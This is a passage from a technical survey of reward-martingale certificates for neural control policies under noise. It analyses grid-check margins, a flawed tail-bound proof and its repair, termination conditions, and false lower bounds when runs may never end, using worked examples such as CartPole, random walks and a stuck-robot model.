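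The margin also grows with the steepness of h, which can make the check impossible to pass. In standard CartPole, a run ends when the pole leans 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians, and every step earns one point. Proving a lower bound of 100 points from the upright position requires a certificate that drops from 100 to about 0 within 0.21 radians, so L_h is at least 476. L_f is at least 1, so with τ = 0.02 the margin μ is at least 0.02 × 476 × 2, or about 19. The check then requires h to rise by 18 on average from every non-terminal grid state. That is impossible at the grid state where h is highest, because h can exceed its highest grid value by at most 0.02 × 476, or about 9.5. A steeper certificate does not help, because the required rise grows along with this limit.

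By this calculation, the best lower bound that could pass on such a grid is about 10 points. Proving a bound of 100 would take a grid roughly ten times finer in each of the four dimensions, and so about 10,000 times as many states. Zhi and colleagues started from τ = 0.02 for CartPole and reduced it by 0.002 after each failed check. They do not list their Lipschitz constants or the angle at which a run ends, so it is unclear how their lower certificates passed.

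The margin above does not apply to controllers that choose from a few fixed actions, as the paper's CartPole and MountainCar policies do. Such a policy jumps from one action to another at certain states, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Noise in the observation makes the probability of each action change gradually from state to state. It should be possible to derive a valid margin from that, but the published proof does not do so.

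Chatterjee and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the computation that the margin requires. Training can penalise steep networks, so that a coarser grid is enough, and the verifier can refine only the grid cells where the check fails.

### Experiments

Zhi and colleagues tested the method on four small problems: CartPole, which has four state variables, and MountainCar, B1 and B2, which have two each. In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. B1 and B2 are control problems from an earlier study of which states a neural controller can reach. The policies were networks with two or three layers of 100 to 300 units. They added noise to every state variable, either Gaussian with standard deviation σ or uniform between −r and r.

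Training and checking took the following total times, in seconds on a 32-core workstation. A "regions" policy takes one fixed action per region, and a "continuous" policy works directly on the real-valued state.

| Task and noise | Policy | Upper certificate | Lower certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, σ = 0.1 | Regions | 1,663 | 1,987 |
| CartPole, σ = 0.1 | Continuous | 2,076 | 2,302 |
| CartPole, r = 0.2 | Regions | 1,310 | 1,616 |
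| CartPole, r = 0.2 | Continuous | 1,427 | 1,658 |
| B1, σ = 0.3 | Regions | 546 | 670 |
| B1, σ = 0.3 | Continuous | 623 | 1,036 |
| B1, r = 0.5 | Regions | 577 | 856 |
| B1, r = 0.5 | Continuous | 647 | 1,225 |

Bounding the expected reward from above and below requires two certificates, which together take about 73 minutes for the slowest CartPole policy. Certifying policies with regions was faster in every case, by up to 35%, because the verifier can compute their expected values exactly.

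The choice of grid mattered more than the type of policy. With τ = 0.04, the upper certificates for CartPole, B1 and B2 all timed out. MountainCar needed three rounds and 3,484 seconds with τ = 0.014, but only one round and 1,240 seconds with τ = 0.01. A finer grid takes longer to check, but it allows a smaller margin, so fewer candidates fail. (The appendix gives 1,427 seconds for a B1 certificate that takes 623 in the main results. The higher figure matches a CartPole entry exactly and is probably a copying error.)

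These grids become impractical as the number of state variables grows. With τ = 0.02, covering a square with sides of length 1 takes about 2,500 grid states. The four-dimensional equivalent takes about 100 million, because the allowed distance is split among more coordinates. The satellite described earlier needs at least six variables for its orientation and rotation, plus more for the speeds of its wheels.

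Zhi and colleagues conclude that the bounds "tightly enclose" the simulated results, but they compare the two only in plots, without a table of values. Because the training targets also came from simulated runs, close agreement shows only that the training reached its targets. Whether the bounds are valid depends on the check.

The targets are also wide, because training stops lowering the upper bound on the average reward once it reaches the best of 200 runs, even though the bound could lie well below that. Leaving out the third penalty made the bounds visibly looser. Stronger noise lowered the reward in MountainCar but did not noticeably change the gap between the bounds, and the researchers leave open what determines that gap.

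### The bound on bad runs

Zhi and colleagues also offer a tail bound. For any threshold c above the upper bound on the expectation, their theorem states that

P(R ≥ c) ≤ α + β · exp(−γ · c²)

with constants α, β and γ that depend on the system and the certificate. A matching formula covers unusually low rewards. The proof contains an error, and the theorem as printed is false.

The proof uses the same running total Y as before. Let λ be the distance between c and the upper bound, so that c = h(s_0) − K + λ. In any run with R ≥ c, Y rises by at least λ from start to end. The proof then fixes a number n and splits these runs by whether they last more than n steps. The longer runs have a total probability of at most P(T > n), which is small if the system has the concentration property.

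For runs that end within n steps, the proof requires the probability that Y rises by λ over the whole run. The appendix replaces this total change, Y_T − Y_0, with the change in the first step, Y_1 − Y_0, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to that single step. But many small steps can add up to λ even when no single step comes close to it.

The repair is simple. Nothing changes after a run has ended, so for these runs the value of Y at the end is also its value at step n. Hoeffding's inequality for n steps then gives

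P(R ≥ h(s_0) − K + λ) ≤ P(T > n) + exp(−2λ² / (n · w²))

where w is the width of the range within which Y can change in one step. The printed proof also makes this range too narrow. If h changes by at most m per step, the proof uses w = 2m, which ignores the fact that rewards vary. A safe value is w = 2m + r_max − r_min.

A good test is to find the probability that the total reward is 20 or more in a task that lasts exactly 100 steps. Each step earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the expected remaining reward is always 0, and h = 0 is an exact certificate. Rewards range from −1 to +1, so the width w is 2.

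| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.028 |
| Repaired bound, exp(−2 × 20² / (100 × 2²)) | 0.135 |
| One-step term, exp(−2 × 20² / 2²) | e^(−200), about 10^(−87) |

When n = 100, P(T > n) is zero, so the last row is the entire bound from the one-step argument. It is far below the true probability. The table uses the correct width for this row. With the printed width, 2m would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero.

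The final step of the proof, which rewrites the exponential in terms of c², also contains an error. When the upper bound on the expectation is positive, the printed constants are wrong for any c more than 1.5 times that bound. Leaving the repaired formula in terms of λ avoids this.

*Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) supports the correction. It splits the cumulative reward over a fixed number of steps into a sum of random deviations, one per step, and its bound uses the sum of the squared limits on those deviations. In the 100-step example, the bound guarantees that the total lies within about 27 of zero with at least 95% probability.

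The repaired bound is valid but can be loose. In the tank example, a run from a full tank ends at −10 or below with probability 0.02. With the exact certificate, Y changes by between −2 and +1 per minute, so w = 3, and λ is the distance from −4.5 to −10, or 5.5. A small n leaves many longer runs unaccounted for, while a large n weakens the exponential term. The bound is 0.43 for n = 3, 0.34 for n = 5 and 0.71 for n = 20. The best of these improves only modestly on the 0.5 from Markov's inequality.

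Zhi and colleagues ran 200 simulations from each of 200 initial states, and their calculated tail bounds stayed above the simulated frequencies. The flawed formula can still give bounds that hold in simulation when the certificate is steep, because a large m widens the one-step range and may hide the missing factor n. These results therefore do not show that the formula is safe to use for other systems.

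### Later work

Since 2024, researchers have developed several related certificates, mostly for properties other than reward. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), from the same group, addresses safety.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) computes the loss from guaranteed bounds over whole regions of the state space, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. A loss of zero in the training loop does not prove this, because that loss is computed from samples. Conversely, if a certificate satisfies the conditions with some margin, its loss under the new method is zero once the regions are small enough. The method covers systems that change continuously under random noise, and it proves a minimum probability of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. It could in principle be adapted to reward martingales, since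 their conditions are also inequalities between expected values.

In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) derive certificates from the expected discounted reward V(s) from each state s, which many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate. Suppose a system earns one point for each step it spends in a target, never leaves the target after entering it, and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. In the target, V is 10. If the system enters the target with probability 0.5 at each step, V is about 8.18 outside it. The function 10 − V is then 0 in the target and about 1.82 outside, and it falls by about 0.91 in expectation at each step before arrival, so it is a ranking supermartingale.

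Their theorems extend this to more complicated requirements, such as visiting one place again and again, and they hold for continuous state spaces. The experiments used a small grid world, where the researchers could compute V exactly. A learned V would only be approximate, so it would need a separate check. Such a certificate proves that the system meets the requirement with probability 1, but it does not bound the reward the operator originally cared about.

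In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed certificates for expected reward that work for any Markov decision process with finitely many states. They proved the underlying theory in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and provide a formally verified checker. They also extended Storm, a widely used tool for analysing probabilistic models, to produce a certificate along with its result. An engineer who can describe a controller by a finite model, as with the tank, can therefore certify its expected reward without grids or Lipschitz constants.

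Nothing comparable exists yet for neural controllers with continuous states. None of the tools in the July 2026 overview by Marzari and colleagues uses reward martingales.

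## Checking that the task ends

Simulation cannot establish the finite expected termination time that reward martingales require, because every recorded run is finite.

### Possible, certain and finite on average

"The task ends" can mean that the end can be reached from every state, that the system reaches it with probability 1, or that the expected number of steps E[T] is finite. A random walk shows how these conditions differ. A walker starts at position 1 and stops on reaching 0. At each step, it moves one position away from 0 with probability p, and otherwise one position towards 0.

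| p | Is the end possible from every position? | Probability of reaching 0 | E[T] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | 2/3 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1 | Infinite |
| 0.4 | Yes | 1 | 5 |

In a system with finitely many states, the three properties are equivalent. If the end is possible from every state, there are a number N and a probability q > 0 such that, from any state, the system ends within N steps with probability at least q, so E[T] is at most N/q. The tank controller empties the tank within two minutes with probability at least 0.4 from either level, so E[T] is at most 5 minutes (the exact value is 3.25). An engineer with a finite model therefore only has to search for states from which no path leads to the end, such as a jammed pump. With infinitely many states, this check can fail because q may shrink towards zero from one state to the next.

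### A false bound for a task that is certain to end

Take the walk with p = 0.5 and let every reward be zero, so the cumulative reward is always 0. Try h(x) = x as a lower reward submartingale:

pre_h(x) = 0 + 0.5 · (x + 1) + 0.5 · (x − 1) = x

This equals h(x), so h passes the test. It is 0 at the end, so K' = 0 and the formula gives E[R] ≥ h(1) − 0 = 1, which is false. The walk ends with probability 1, and h changes by exactly 1 per step. The only condition missing is a finite E[T]. (This is the gambler with unlimited credit again, with x as the distance from the goal.)

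After 100 steps, about 8% of walkers are still walking, at an average position of 12.6. After 10,000 steps, 0.8% remain, at an average position of 125. The fraction remaining times their average position is always 1, and the formula wrongly includes this product as reward. The function h(x) = 1,000,000x also passes the test, which would then wrongly guarantee a reward of at least a million.

Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2019), in *Aiming Low Is Harder*, explain why lower bounds are more vulnerable than upper ones. When rewards are never negative, the equation pre_h = h can have many non-negative solutions, and the expected reward is the smallest. For the walk, every multiple of x is a solution, and the smallest is zero. Any non-negative function that passes the upper test lies above the smallest solution, so it is a valid upper bound, but a function that passes the lower test may lie below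 one of the larger solutions and still exceed the smallest. Hark and colleagues therefore use the optional stopping theorem to derive side conditions, which they add to the lower test.

The false bound depends on positions that can grow without limit. On a compact state space, a continuous h is bounded. If the task ends with probability 1, the fraction of runs still going tends to zero, and so does that fraction multiplied by the average h over those runs. Termination with probability 1 is therefore enough for a valid bound, as long as the rewards are all nonnegative or all nonpositive.

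The problem returns when rewards can be positive or negative. Suppose the walker earns +1 for a step away from 0 and −1 for a step towards it. The total from position 1 to 0 is always −1, but h = 0 passes the lower test, because the average reward per step is zero, and gives the false bound E[R] ≥ 0. Requiring a compact state space does not help, because the position x can be stored as 1/(x + 1), which stays between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore needs a finite E[T] when rewards have both signs.

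### Ranking supermartingales

A ranking supermartingale is a function η on states that is never negative and, for some fixed ε > 0, satisfies the following inequality at every non-terminal state s:

E[η(next state)] ≤ η(s) − ε

The proof that E[T] is finite takes only a few lines. Let m be the smaller of T and a fixed number n. The sum η(s_m) + ε · m does not rise in expectation, because each step before the end lowers η by at least ε on average and adds exactly ε. Its expected value is therefore at most η(s_0). Since η is never negative, ε · E[m] is at most η(s_0) too. This holds for every n, so letting n grow gives

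E[T] ≤ η(s_0) / ε

The argument does not assume in advance that the task ends, because it uses a capped time and removes the cap only in the last step. For the walk with p = 0.4, η(x) = x falls by 0.2 per step on average, so E[T] is at most 1/0.2 = 5, and this bound is exact. For p = 0.5, the same function does not fall on average, and no other function can work, since it would imply that E[T] is finite when it is actually infinite.

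Markov's inequality turns the result into a limit on long runs: the probability that T is at least t is at most η(s_0)/(ε · t). If η can change only within a range of width w per step, Zhi and colleagues derive a much stronger limit. When a run is still going after n steps, η(s_n) + ε · n is at least ε · n, so this sum has risen by at least ε · n − η(s_0) since the start. Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales limits the probability of such a rise. For n > η(s_0)/ε it gives

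P(T > n) ≤ exp(−2 · (ε · n − η(s_0))² / (n · w²))

A ranking supermartingale with bounded steps also proves that the probability of the task still running after n steps falls at least exponentially for large n. This is the concentration property, which the tail bound on reward requires.

For the tank, the expected remaining time is a ranking supermartingale with ε = 1. Its values are 3.25 at level 2, 2 at level 1 and 0 at the end, and it changes by between −2 and 0 per minute, so w = 2. The probability that a run from a full tank lasts more than 20 minutes is then at most 0.0009. Markov's inequality gives a bound of 0.15, and the true probability is about 0.0000025.

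### Learning the certificate for a neural policy

Researchers in program analysis introduced ranking supermartingales in 2013 to prove that randomised programs halt. In 2022, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues adapted them in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* to prove that a system controlled by a neural policy is stable, meaning that it reaches a target region and stays there. They assume that the system never leaves the region after entering it, so they only need to prove that it enters.

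The certificate V is a neural network, trained and checked in an earlier form of the loop that Zhi and colleagues use for rewards. At each grid state s, the verifier checks that the expected next value of V is below V(s) − μ, where μ is the same margin for the states between grid points. V may be negative during training, since adding a constant afterwards makes it non-negative. If the check fails at some grid states, the learner samples more next states from them but keeps the same grid.

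Zhi and colleagues cover the whole state space with a grid, then check only the non-terminal grid states. Their proof has a gap at the boundary, because a state just outside the terminal region may be covered only by terminal grid states, which are not checked. Using the grid from the older method of Lechner and colleagues closes the gap, because it covers the non-terminal region with grid states that are themselves non-terminal.

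Lechner and colleagues tested the method on two systems, each with two state variables and disturbed by random noise. One is a linear system whose control input must lie between −1 and 1. The other is an inverted pendulum, described by its angle and angular velocity. The absolute values of the two variables may add up to at most 0.5, and the target region is where they add up to at most 0.2.

| System | Grid distance τ | Rounds | Total time |
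|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.002 | 4 | 559 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.01 | 2 | 176 s |

For the pendulum, they also computed bounds on the expected time to reach the target. The contour lines on their plot run from 2 to 18 steps, depending on the starting state. Both problems are small, and with more state variables this grid becomes impractical too.

Their exponential bound on long runs needs a correction. The printed version uses a limit c on how far the *state* moves in one step, but c has to limit the change in V. Otherwise, simply multiplying V by a large constant would improve the bound. For a machine that ends with probability 0.05 at each step, the probability of a long run shrinks by 5% per step, but the printed formula could make it shrink by almost 40%. The version by Zhi and colleagues correctly uses the change in the certificate.

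Zhi and colleagues first applied Lechner's method to their noisy controllers, then computed reward bounds only for those that passed. Their timing tables cover only the reward certificates, so they don't show how much time this first check adds.

### Newer certificates

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a version of the loop without a grid. A solver for logical formulas over real numbers searches the whole domain for a state that violates the inequality, and returns any it finds as a counterexample. Abate still lists scalable solutions and well-maintained software among the field's needs. Some newer work drops the solver and gives only a statistical guarantee on the certificate.

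The certificates that Abate and colleagues derive from discounted value functions can be hard to check for long tasks. Their theorem requires a single limit H on the expected time to the target from every state where the certificate must fall. If the system never leaves the target after reaching it, the certificate falls by at least γ^(H − 1) per step. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, this guaranteed fall is only about 0.00004 on a certificate with values between 0 and 100, so a small error in a learned value function could easily hide it. In their grid world, the method certified all the policies that met their requirements and rejected the others, including one that reached its target with probability 0.176.

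Several recent papers aim to prove only that a task ends with probability 1. Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems*, study certificates made of two functions. The drift function grows without limit far from the origin but does not rise in expectation outside some bounded region, which stops the system from escaping to infinity. At each step, the variant function has at least a minimum chance of falling by at least a minimum amount, and these minimums may depend on the value of the drift function. Such a pair exists exactly when the system reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

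One of their examples is a random walk on the real line, with steps drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and a target region around zero. The distance |x| works as a drift function, but no quadratic function does, because the average of x² rises by 1/3 at every step. A tool that searches only among quadratic functions would therefore find no drift function, even though the walk is certain to reach the target. They also construct a polynomial system that is certain to reach its target but has no polynomial certificate.

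*Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Almost-Sure Reachability of Stochastic Polynomial Systems* (2025) turns the conditions on the two functions into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for individual starting states. The system reaches the target from a state with probability 1 exactly when some certificate covers that state.

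None of these certificates proves that E[T] is finite. For the walk that produced the false bound, h(x) = x is a valid drift function, so the same function can help prove that the walk ends and also give a false bound on its reward. An engineer can combine one of these certificates with a reward martingale if the state space is compact and the rewards never change sign. Otherwise, a ranking supermartingale is the safer choice.

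### What the hardness results mean

Kaminski and Katoen (2015) proved in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* that no algorithm can decide for every randomised program whether it ends with probability 1, or whether its expected running time is finite. They also proved that deciding whether a program ends with probability 1 is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on all inputs, which is harder than the halting problem for one input. Deciding whether the expected time is finite for one input is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program fails to halt on some input. Deciding whether it is finite for every input, as reward martingales require for initial states, is harder still.

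The proof for a single input uses a program that simulates an ordinary program Q on one input after another. After each simulated step, the simulator tosses a coin to decide whether to stop, so it ends with probability 1, but its expected running time may be infinite. Whenever Q halts on an input, the simulator idles for 2^x steps, where x is the number of tosses so far. It gets that far with probability 1/2^x, so each idle period adds one step to the expected time. If Q halts on every input, there are infinitely many of these additions and the expected time is infinite. If Q runs forever on some input, the simulator never gets past that input, and the expected time is finite.

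These results apply to programs whose variables can grow without limit. They show that no tool can give the right answer for every such program, but not that any particular controller is hard to check. For a finite model of a controller, a search of the transitions determines whether the task ends.

With a fixed policy and known noise, a ranking supermartingale exists whenever the expected remaining time is finite from every state, because the expected remaining time is itself one, with ε = 1. The difficulty is finding one that a network can represent and a verifier can check. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) proves that real-valued ranking supermartingales are no longer sufficient in general if an operator or the environment can make arbitrary choices during the run.

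### When the reward certificate is proof enough

A reward certificate that passes Zhi and colleagues' grid check often proves finite termination by itself. An upper certificate does so if the largest possible reward, r_max, is positive, and a lower certificate does so if the smallest possible reward, r_min, is negative.

Whether an upper certificate shows that the task ends depends on r_max, not on the margin ζ = r_max + μ that the verifier uses at grid states. With r_max = −1 and μ = 1.2, ζ is positive, but μ only covers the error between grid states, where h may rise by as much as 1.

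If every step earns at least some fixed positive amount, a lower bound holds even without a termination proof. Either E[T] is finite and the theorem applies, or E[T] is infinite and so is the expected reward. The same reasoning covers upper bounds when every step has a cost. That leaves the cases where the extreme reward is exactly zero:

| Bound on reward | Extreme reward | Is a separate termination proof needed? |
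|---|---|---|
| Upper | r_max > 0 | No: h proves E[T] ≤ (h(s_0) − min h) / r_max |
| Upper | r_max = 0 | Yes |
| Upper | r_max < 0 | No: if E[T] is infinite, the expected reward is minus infinity |
| Lower | r_min < 0 | No: h proves E[T] ≤ (max h − h(s_0)) / (−r_min) |
| Lower | r_min = 0 | Yes |
| Lower | r_min > 0 | No: if E[T] is infinite, the expected reward is infinite |

A ceiling on a controller's energy bill is a lower bound on negative rewards, and the certificate for it also proves termination. A guaranteed minimum output needs more care if the controller earns points for each finished item and nothing while idle, because r_min is then zero. A guaranteed *minimum* cost also needs more care if some steps cost nothing.

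In the zero cases, the engineer can require a slightly larger change at each grid state. A lower certificate that has to rise by an extra 0.01 per step proves termination by itself, but the bound loosens by about one point for a run of 100 steps. If no such certificate passes and the rewards are non-negative, the engineer can still use a lower bound on the total from the first n steps. This needs no termination proof, because later rewards can only add to the total.

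All this applies to the published check. If the check instead used the actual reward at each state, an upper certificate would be guaranteed to prove termination only if every reward were positive.

### Tasks that the assumption excludes

Finite termination rules out three kinds of task:

- **Continuing tasks.** The gas plant and the satellite have no terminal state, so T is infinite on every run.
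- **Tasks where the policy may get stuck or cycle.** In MountainCar, a noise-free policy that builds up too little speed can rock back and forth forever. A small risk is enough: if a pump jams for good in one run out of a thousand, E[T] is infinite even though 99.9% of runs end.
- **Tasks that end only in failure, if the policy is good enough never to fail.**

CartPole belongs to the last group. In the standard Gymnasium version, a run terminates in failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. A run that avoids both is truncated after 500 steps, or 200 in an older version. This cap is not part of the terminal set, so a policy that balances the pole indefinitely violates the assumption. Improving a policy can therefore make its reward impossible to certify by this method.

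Sensor noise can make E[T] finite again, but possibly too large to certify in practice. Suppose ten pushes to the right in a row end the run from any state, and noise makes the policy push right with probability at least 0.1 at every step. Then, by the argument for finite systems, E[T] ≤ 10/0.1^10, which is 100 billion steps, or about 63 years at 50 steps per second. The true value may be far smaller. But if a policy really lasted that long, its certificate would have to fall from an enormous value to nearly zero within 12 degrees, and no practical grid could check it.

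The noise in the experiments by Zhi and colleagues was much stronger. Its standard deviation was 0.1 on every variable, almost half the 0.21 radians of tilt at which the standard version of CartPole ends a run, so frequent falls would not be surprising. They do not mention a time cap, and their CartPole state includes no clock, so their certificates cannot account for one. If their simulations stopped at a cap, the simulated rewards and the certified bounds are for different tasks.

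Making the step cap part of the task ensures that the task ends, because the number of steps remaining is a ranking supermartingale with ε = 1. However, the grid can then have up to 500 times as many states, and the guarantee covers only ten seconds of balancing.

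## How the bound fails when the task may not end

A certificate can satisfy every reward martingale inequality and still give a false bound if some runs never end. A robot with a single job to finish is enough to show this. While it is working (state W), it earns one point per step. After each step, one of three things happens:

| Next state | Probability | Reward from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working (W) | 0.90 | One point per step while working |
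| Finishes the job (terminal) | 0.09 | None |
| Gets stuck for good (L) | 0.01 | Zero points per step, forever |

In the stuck state, the run continues but earns nothing, so the state is not terminal. The expected reward from W satisfies v(W) = 1 + 0.9 · v(W), so it is 10. One run in ten gets stuck and never ends, so E[T] is infinite. The expected reward is still finite because the robot works for only 10 steps on average.

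### A false bound in each direction

Here are two candidate certificates for the robot:

| State | h, for a lower bound | pre_h | h, for an upper bound | pre_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 110 | 1 + 99 + 10 = 110 | −90 | 1 − 81 − 10 = −90 |
| L | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since pre_h equals h in every row, both candidates pass. The formulas then imply that the expected reward is at least 110 and at most −90, which is impossible.

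The bound fails because the inequality at L only compares h(L) with itself, so h(L) can be any number c. The inequality at W then holds with h(W) = 10 + 0.1 · c. A linear-programming solver looking for the best lower bound would report that there is no finite optimum, because c can be raised without limit, so the user would at least have a warning. A neural certificate trained towards a fixed target gives no such warning, because it could reach a target of 15 as easily as one of 9.

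The grid check of Zhi and colleagues would reject the false upper bound because it counts the largest reward, one point, at every non-terminal state, so h would have to fall by one per step even at L. The false lower bound is more dangerous because the check would accept it. The smallest reward is zero, and this three-state model needs no margin for states in between, so h only has to avoid falling on average. Setting h(W) = 100 and h(L) = 1,000 meets that condition, and the check would wrongly guarantee the robot an expected reward of at least 100.

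### The value left in unfinished runs

To find the error, stop every run at step n if it has not ended by then. The optional stopping theorem holds for capped times without any condition on termination, so a lower certificate gives

E[reward in the first n steps] ≥ h(s_0) − E[h where the run then stands]

For an upper certificate the inequality points the other way. The robot's candidates satisfy pre_h = h, so for them the two sides are equal. After n steps, a fraction 0.9^n of the robots is still working and a fraction 0.1 · (1 − 0.9^n) is stuck. For the candidate with h(W) = 110, this gives:

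| n | Still working | Stuck | Expected h at step n | 110 minus expected h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 110 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 6.5% | 103.5 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 9.9% | 100.05 | 9.95 |
| Limit | 0% | 10% | 100 | 10 |

The last column is the true expected reward up to step n. The false bounds come from subtracting only the value of h at the finish, which is zero, and ignoring the runs that never finish. The residual term is the contribution of those runs to the expected value of h. Subtracting it changes the false lower bound to 110 − 0.1 · 1,000 = 10 and the false upper bound to −90 + 0.1 · 1,000 = 10.

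The residual also did not vanish in the earlier random walk that gave a false bound, because h grew as fast as the fraction of unfinished runs shrank. Here h is bounded, but the fraction of unfinished runs never falls below 10%. A discount factor would make the residual vanish in both cases, but it would also change the quantity being bounded.

An engineer who can prove that the probability of never finishing is at most q can subtract an upper limit on the residual. If rewards are never negative, h is zero at the end, and h never exceeds a positive number H, then the expected reward is at least h(s_0) − q · H. This works best if h is small in the trap. Suppose the smallest limit the engineer can prove is q = 0.12. The candidate with h(L) = 1,000 then gives 110 − 120 = −10, which is useless because rewards are never negative, but the candidate with h(L) = 100 and h(W) = 20 gives 20 − 12 =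 8.

In *The Treachery of Certificates*, Neustroev (2026) describes the general mistake as confusing a certificate with the random process used in the proof, and calls it common even among practitioners. A certificate is a static function that can give rise to many processes, depending on how one stops them, shifts them or compensates for time. For the robot, h plus the points collected so far is a martingale, with an average of 110 at every step n. The mistake is to evaluate this process at the termination time, which a stuck run never reaches.

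### Upper bounds without a termination proof

If the rewards and h are never negative, neither is the residual, so leaving it out of an upper bound only makes the bound looser. This is why Wang and colleagues could drop the termination condition for non-negative costs.

The same result follows from a calculation that never mentions stopping times. Start with the function that is zero everywhere and compute its pre-expectation, then the pre-expectation of the result, and so on. For the robot, the values at W are

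0, 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.439, …

Each number is the expected reward over one more step than the last, and the sequence rises towards 10. If h is non-negative and pre_h ≤ h, then the zero function is at most h. Computing pre-expectations preserves this order, so the next function is at most pre_h, and therefore at most h. The same holds at every later step, so the limit is at most h too.

The limit is called the least fixed point because it is the smallest non-negative function that satisfies pre_h = h. The robot's solutions have the form h(L) = c and h(W) = 10 + 0.1 · c, and the smallest non-negative one has c = 0. The false upper bound had a negative value, c = −1,000. Researchers in program verification call this way of proving upper bounds Park induction.

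If every reward is a cost, the directions swap, and the lower bound is the one that needs no termination proof.

Hark and colleagues relate the asymmetry to Fatou's lemma, a standard result by which the average of the limit of non-negative random quantities is at most the limit of their averages. Value can therefore be lost in the limit but not gained. The false lower certificate starts with 110 points, of which the robots collect 10 on average. The other 100 stay assigned to the stuck robots and never become reward. Such a loss leaves an upper bound valid but can make a lower bound false.

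### When a lower bound is safe

Hark and colleagues give a criterion for when a non-negative h that passes the lower test is a valid lower bound. It involves computing pre-expectations repeatedly, starting from h instead of zero. After n rounds, the result is what the runs have yielded so far plus the average of h over the unfinished ones. The bound is valid if and only if this result tends to the true value as n grows. Starting from 110 and 1,000, every round returns 110 and 1,000.

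They call this property uniform integrability. In plain words, it means that averaging over runs and then letting n grow gives the same answer as following each run to its limit and then averaging. Checking it directly is hard, so they prove that any one of three sets of conditions is enough:

- From each initial state, the number of steps has a fixed limit, and the repeated calculation stays finite.
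- E[T] is finite from every initial state, and the average size of the change in h per step has a fixed limit.
- The task ends with probability 1, and both h and the final payoff are bounded.

The less a condition demands of the task, the more it demands of h. A finite E[T] is not sufficient by itself, as a small game adapted from one of their counterexamples shows. At each step, the game ends with probability 0.5, and otherwise the player earns one point and continues. The expected total is 1 and the game lasts two steps on average. Let k be the number of steps so far, and try h = 1 + 2^k:

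pre_h = 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · (1 + 1 + 2^(k+1)) = 1 + 2^k

This h passes, and at k = 0 it wrongly implies that the expected total is at least 2. After n steps only one game in 2^n is still going, but h in that game is 1 + 2^n, so the residual never falls below 1. The second condition rules out this h because the change in h roughly doubles at every step.

All three sets of conditions require the task to end with probability 1, so none covers the robot. Hark and colleagues show that this requirement cannot simply be dropped. Their counterexample is an endless loop that does nothing, the same kind of loop as the robot's stuck state. The constant 1 passes the lower test for the loop's probability of finishing, but the true probability is zero.

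An older rule, by McIver and Morgan, allows endless runs and applies to bounded quantities measured at the end of a run, such as the probability of finishing. It requires the usual inequality, and also that some positive multiple of h be no larger than the probability of finishing at every state. At L that probability is zero, so h(L) must be zero, and the largest value still allowed at W is 0.9, the exact probability. To apply the rule, the engineer only needs to know that the robot finishes from W with probability at least 0.09, which follows from a single step, since 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09.

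### Lower bounds for tasks that may never end

When rewards are never negative, an engineer can also change the task so that runs end early. This cannot increase a run's total reward, so a lower bound for the shortened task also holds for the original. If the robot's run ends on entering L, E[T] is 10 and the theorem applies. L is now a terminal state, so the value of h there counts towards the constant K' that the formula subtracts. With h(L) = 0 and h(W) = 10, the bound is 10. The old candidate, with h(L) = 1,000, gives a bound of 110 − 1,000 = −890, which is true but useless because the total is never negative.

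An engineer who does not know exactly where the traps are can safely declare a larger region that contains them terminal, but this leaves out any reward the system would have earned there or later. The same idea should work for neural controllers with continuous states, provided the engineer can prove that every run reaches either the original end or the declared region in finite expected time.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Possibly Divergent Probabilistic Programs*, developed this idea into a proof rule for randomised programs. One of their examples is a walker who starts at position 1, moves down with probability 1/3 and up with probability 2/3. The walker reaches 0 with probability exactly 1/2. If the walk also stops at an artificial barrier M, it ends with probability 1, and the probability of stopping at 0 is a lower bound:

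| Barrier M | Lower bound on the probability of reaching 0 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 0.4995 |

With a finite barrier, a model checker can compute these numbers directly. Feng and colleagues prove that the error can be made arbitrarily small. They apply the rule to a three-dimensional random walk, which returns to its origin with a probability of only about 0.34. However, no single barrier gives the exact value.

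A newer rule can. Kura, Unno and Tsukada (2025), in *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points*, use three non-negative functions:

1. U is an upper bound, so pre_U ≤ U.
2. R is finite and falls in expectation by at least U(s) at every non-terminal state s.
3. h passes the lower test and never exceeds U.

Under these conditions h is a valid lower bound. For the robot:

| State | U | R | Expected R after the step | h |
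|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 100 | 0.9 · 100 = 90 | 10 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R falls by 10 at W, as required, and need not fall at L because U is zero there. R starts at 100 and cannot drop below zero, so the expected values of U over all steps of a run add up to at most 100. An infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms tend to zero. Since h is never larger than U, the residual tends to zero too. An ordinary ranking supermartingale, which corresponds to U = 1, cannot exist here because it would have to fall by a fixed amount at L. The false certificate fails because h(L) = 1,000 exceeds U(L) = 0.

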